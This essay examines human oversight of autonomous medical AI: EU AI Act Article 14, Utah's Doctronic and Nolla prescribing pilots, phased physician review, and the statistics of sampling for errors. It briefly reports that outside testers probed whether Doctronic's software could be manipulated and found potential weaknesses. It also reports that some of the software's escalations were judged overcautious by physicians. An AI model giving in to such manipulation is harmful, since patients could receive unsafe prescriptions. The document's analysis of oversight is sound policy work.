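No specialist reads the image, so nobody at the clinic can catch a wrong diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker takes on liability by contract instead of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. HeartWise's licence, by contrast, left the final decision to the doctors.

Holding the maker liable is fairer, since it designed the test and the clinic's staff mostly take the photographs. But a contract between a maker and a clinic mainly settles which of them pays, and a patient could still try to sue the clinic. The clinic would presumably remain responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to refer a patient after a positive result.

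The maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but this count does not show how many patients they test. In 2023 the maker studied LumineticsGo, a newer version with a handheld camera, at eight primary care sites.

The FDA cleared a competing test, EyeArt, in 2020. In a study of 30,405 screening episodes from England's national screening programme, EyeArt detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed a referral. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of another test, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the test's maker. All these products look for the same disease, so their success is little evidence of whether software could work alone where a positive result leads straight to treatment.

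### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people doing so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
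- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The maker of an autonomous eye test could probably comply if clinic staff could recognise a fault, set aside a suspicious result and switch the system off. The Act is much stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on a match until two people have separately verified it, with narrow exceptions for uses such as border control.

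The Act addresses automation bias more weakly than the FDA does. The FDA refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions because the clinician has no time to check it. Article 14 only requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of the bias. That may not be enough, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in using AI.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on makers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A maker can put a warning on the screen, for example, but the hospital controls the radiologist's workload. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

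Regulators may also find Article 14 hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Planted errors could provide a measurable test, but someone would still have to decide what share an overseer must catch.

### Which medical and fraud systems the Act covers

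*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) notes that the Act treats most medical AI as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, generally falls into this category if an independent body must assess the device before sale. That includes most software that helps diagnose disease. Systems that triage emergency patients are also on the Act's high-risk list.

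Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI, largely doesn't apply to banks' fraud detectors. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 therefore covers a model that scores a customer for a loan, but not one that blocks her payment as suspicious. If a fraud alert leads the bank to wrongly close her account, she has to rely on other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

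The exception is part of the entry on credit, so it does not cover every accusation of fraud. Annex III separately lists AI used to monitor workers or end their contracts, which could include software like Uber's. It also lists AI that public authorities use to revoke or reclaim benefits. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS might still fall outside the Act, because MiDAS followed only fixed rules written by people, and the Act generally does not count such programs as AI.

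Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also generally exempt, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital that installs a diagnostic tool in October 2026 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

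## Utah's prescribing pilots, where physician review is phased out

The maker of the eye test had to measure its accuracy in a trial before clinics could use it without a specialist. Utah is gathering much of its evidence while patients are already using the software. At first, a physician checks each of the AI's prescriptions before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good, physicians check prescriptions after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually they check only a sample.

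Doctronic, an American telehealth company, signed the first of these agreements in October 2025. Its software renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure.

### How Utah suspends its own rules

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. In 2024 its legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company's AI product and study the results. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the industry's regulator must also sign each waiver agreement. For medicine, that regulator is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

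An agreement can last up to 12 months. The office can extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time, and can end it at any time. Federal law still applies, so the FDA could decide that the software is a medical device. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) noted that the agency had taken no position.

### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of Doctronic's pilot. It is labeled "draft" but has signatures from October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a newer prescription. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses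 and lab tests, and whether the drug still works. Then it either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug that the law restricts because people may abuse it). Even within these limits, some renewals require judgment. Suppose a woman who weighs 58 kg has taken 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day since she was 78. When she turns 80, she meets two of the three criteria for the 2.5 mg dose. Her bottle, records and request still match, but the old dose now puts her at greater risk of bleeding. Apixaban is on Doctronic's list, so the software would have to detect that she had turned 80 and escalate the case.

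Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, written by a team that included the company's founders. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study provides little evidence on whether the software would detect that a long-standing prescription had become unsafe.

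### Before, afterwards, then a sample

Schedule B of the agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month |

Schedule B originally required only 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The office has since changed the rule, so each medication group now needs 250 renewals and the office's approval before it can leave Phase One. The office also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list.

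The change was an improvement. The list had about 190 drugs, so 250 renewals spread evenly would have been little more than one per drug. But renewals of common drugs such as statins would have filled most of the quota, and physicians might have seen only a handful for blood thinners. The list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If each class has its own quota of 250, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last class leaves Phase One.

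Review after the fact is more useful for a renewal than for a bank payment. If a physician finds a mistake two days after a 90-day renewal, she can phone the patient, who still has 88 days of tablets. But she may be too late if the mistake causes a bleed on the first day.

Some human checks remain in Phase Three. The software labels its renewals so pharmacists know where they came from, and a pharmacist who doubts one can send it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. But if a patient has missed a kidney test she needed, both she and the pharmacist may be unaware of it.

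### The medical board asks for a suspension

Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the law said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device", but the state's medical board, which advises it on licensing doctors, disagreed.

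In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

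The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data with them, and complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

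The officials' reply was a good reason not to suspend Phase One. It did not settle whether Phase Three would be safe, because it relied on a physician approving each renewal, which would no longer happen by then. The officials did say that the software would have to perform well in the earlier phases first, so Phase Three's safety depends on how strictly those phases test it.

The board may also have compared the software with an ideal doctor. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If a busy practice renews apixaban from a list at the end of the day, software that asks about bleeding every time could be safer, even if it misses more than a doctor who examines the patient. But neither side produced figures on how many errors doctors make in renewals, so nobody can tell how good the software needs to be.

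### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

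| AI output | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

The six requests in the second row matter most for deciding whether to withdraw review. In Phase Three, most of them would go to the pharmacy without a physician asking for the missing information. Some of those patients might be harmed, but others might only avoid a pointless delay, because doctors sometimes ask for another blood test when the patient doesn't need one.

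After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its software and the physicians disagreed, and rated them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had put safety measures first.

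The nine overcautious escalations delay treatment for people who could have had it at once, but the office said it was not rushing to reduce them. That is sensible while it knows so little about renewals that should have been escalated. It also means that physicians would still see about a third of all requests in Phase Three, because they would handle the 28 escalated requests and sample four to seven of the 72 renewals.

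### Doctronic's physicians as judges of its software

The agreement refers to Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians" and does not require the reviewers to be independent of the company. How often they agree with the AI helps determine when Doctronic can reduce the number of reviews it pays for. If a review takes three minutes and a physician costs $150 an hour, each review costs $7.50, but Doctronic was charging patients only $4 per renewal. At those rates, the company would lose money on every renewal in Phase One, and a physician who raised many doubts would prolong the losses.

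The 9% disagreement rate suggests that the reviewers were not approving everything, and none of this shows that they were lenient. They may still have missed errors because, according to TechTarget, they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, the reviewer would have had no answer to consider.

A patient's ordinary health record could fill some of those gaps. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists better health-record requirements and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot.

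According to the slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the agreement rates could be the same even if the AI's mistakes were worse. Two physicians may disagree about whether a cholesterol test from 13 months ago is recent enough, while the AI may overlook a drug interaction that both would have caught.

The finding also makes a high pass mark look odd. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report its agreement rate but does not set a minimum. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric drugs, requires over 98% agreement for the first 250 requests and over 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

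If two physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, a human physician would almost certainly fail that test. Legion's drug list is much narrower, so its physicians may disagree less often. If they don't, the pass mark would make the review worse, because the easiest way to pass would be to hire reviewers who seldom question the software.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

Even a perfect reviewer cannot learn much about rare errors from a few hundred cases. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

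(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. So 250 cases without a serious error are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. If the software then renewed 10,000 prescriptions without prior review, as many as 120 could be seriously wrong.

The table below gives the same limit for other numbers of cases, and the chance that the reviewers would see at least one serious error if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

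| Cases reviewed | Highest true rate compatible with no serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one if 1 in 1,000 is seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Phase Two therefore adds useful evidence, because 1,250 cases can rule out much lower error rates than 250 can. But the physician also has to recognise the errors she sees. If she notices only half, roughly the share of wrong mammogram ratings that the most experienced radiologists caught, the true error rate could be about 2.4% even if she finds no errors in 250 cases.

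The change to medication groups also helps with this. An error that affects only blood thinners might not appear in 250 mixed renewals, but it is more likely to appear in 250 blood thinner renewals. However, the limit for each group is still 1.2%, and a rate that might be tolerable for an allergy tablet would be alarming for apixaban.

In Phase Three, suppose the software issues 2,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 is seriously wrong, which makes two serious errors a month. A 5% sample contains 100 renewals and has about a 10% chance of including either error. On average, reviewers would take about ten months to come across a serious error, and by then about 20 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal.

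Sampling is much better at detecting a sudden decline in the software's performance. If a faulty update raised the rate of serious errors to 2%, the same sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one. The state could therefore use sampling to detect large failures, but it would need other evidence to show that serious errors are rare enough.

Tests with invented patients could provide some of that evidence at lower cost. A tester could submit 100 requests that the software should escalate, such as the one from the woman who has just turned 80, and count how many it renews. This would measure how well the software handles known dangers, but not how often they arise among real patients. An outside team tested whether people could manipulate Doctronic's software and found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but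 ordinary users can still give wrong answers by accident.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

A Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026 goes further by letting AI diagnose patients and start new treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes how patients of Nolla Health, a digital health company, upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The software then recommends a treatment for mild to moderate acne. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and must refuse or escalate cases involving children, pregnancy or severe acne.

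The stages resemble Doctronic's but are shorter. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before they go to a pharmacy and the next 400 afterwards. KSL instead puts the second stage at about 500 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month in the third stage.

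The office also describes stricter conditions than in Doctronic's original agreement:

- Two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.
- Physicians must agree with the software at least 95% of the time before review can move to the second stage, and the software must not have missed any case that it should have stopped.
- A serious injury or critical system failure returns the software to full physician review.

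Two reviewers are worth having if they work separately. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. They will catch fewer if both rely on the same blurred photograph or both see the AI's answer first.

A 95% pass mark is hard to test on 100 cases, because software with a true agreement rate of 93% would still pass by chance about 29% of the time. The office refers to results across "hundreds of cases", which would be a better test than the 100 in press accounts. Nolla says its software agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in internal tests, but the company's own test cases may be clearer than the photographs patients take at home.

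If 100 cases showed no serious errors, the state could rule out only a serious error rate above 3%. That may be acceptable if the worst likely result is skin irritation from a cream, and the restrictions on drugs and patients make serious harm less likely. Nolla's task is harder than Doctronic's in another respect, because no doctor has already made a diagnosis. A patient's photograph might show a condition other than acne, and the 100 cases may not include one like that.

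The October announcement included two other pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI, which renews existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, whose software assigns diagnosis codes and drafts exercises for pelvic-floor problems. In the initial phase, licensed clinicians review the output of both before it takes effect. Outside evaluators will also review future proposals.

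### The physician named on the prescription

Every AI renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even in Phase Three, when that physician will never see most of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a physician approves each renewal, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the software, and that a practitioner is therefore accountable for every order.

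The agreement weakens that accountability. In Schedule A, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain conduct rules against a provider solely because she is the named prescriber on AI renewals, as long as she does not interact directly with a patient or another healthcare provider. The office has said publicly that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this waiver.

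The waiver is reasonable because it would be unfair to revoke a doctor's licence over a renewal she never saw and the state had allowed software to issue. She is less of a "moral crumple zone" than a radiologist whose hospital gave her a tool she did not choose. The waiver probably does not protect a physician who carelessly approves a renewal in Phase One, because she has done more than lend her name.

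But the condition about contact could discourage useful intervention. Under its wording, a named prescriber keeps her protection if she leaves the renewals alone but might lose it if she phones a patient about a doubtful one. The condition is presumably meant to keep doctors who treat patients subject to ordinary discipline, but the state could protect a prescriber who steps in to prevent harm without excusing careless treatment.

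The waiver covers only discipline by the state, so an injured patient can still sue. In Phase One, the patient would argue that a careful physician would not have approved the renewal. In Phase Three, the named physician makes no decision about the individual patient, so the patient would have to argue that the protocol was carelessly designed, that the physician should not have agreed to be named on it, or that Doctronic tested or monitored its software badly. Those claims require evidence about the whole system, which is harder to get than one doctor's notes.

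Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who studied software lawsuits, criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum*, and TechTarget reports that she finds it unclear about Doctronic's accountability if AI errors injure patients. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that she also credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results.

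Her criticism is fair. The contract preserves whatever legal remedies patients already have, but American courts have seldom had to decide who was careless when software made a medical decision alone. The state has since dealt with some related problems. Its slides for the medical board list new user terms that clarify liability. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla could not protect itself through its user terms the way HeartWise did through its licence, but a patient would still have to prove that the company was liable.

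### Insurance for a $4 renewal

A successful claim is of little use if the company cannot pay. The office says companies in the programme must either hold malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Doctronic's 2025 agreement requires adequate financial resources but has no insurance clause. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company had bought a malpractice policy that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

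Outside insurance protects patients better than self-insurance, where the company pays claims from its own money. A young company that made the same mistake in hundreds of renewals might not have enough to pay the claims. An insurer also has a reason to examine the software's errors before setting a premium, and unlike Doctronic's reviewers, it gains nothing from moving to Phase Three early.

The insurer would be as short of data as the state. Suppose a serious injury costs $500,000 in compensation. If Doctronic spent its whole $4 fee on claims, it could afford one such payment for every 125,000 renewals. Most seriously wrong renewals would not lead to a successful claim, so the fee could cover claims even if such errors were more frequent than that. But 1,250 reviewed cases are too few to show whether claims will be that rare, so the insurer would have to rely partly on what it knows about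 human doctors.

### Updates and the end of the first year

Withdrawing review in stages resembles how hospitals train young doctors, who work under close supervision until they show they can manage without it. But a doctor's judgment rarely changes overnight, whereas an update can change how software treats every patient at once. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a system after approval without the same scrutiny.

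Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to its guidelines and continuous improvement of the system, but no clause returns the software to Phase One after a major update. If Doctronic replaced its language model in Phase Three, the 250 renewals that physicians had checked in each group would be evidence about the old model. Requiring another 250 checks after every small change would be excessive, but the company could rerun a fixed set of difficult test cases and resume physician review before renewals if the new version did worse.

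The first term of the agreement ran until October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ended. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that any continuation requires a decision from the office. An extension would not move any group of drugs out of Phase One, since that requires separate approval. Without an extension, the suspended rules apply again, and only a licensed professional can authorise the prescription renewals.
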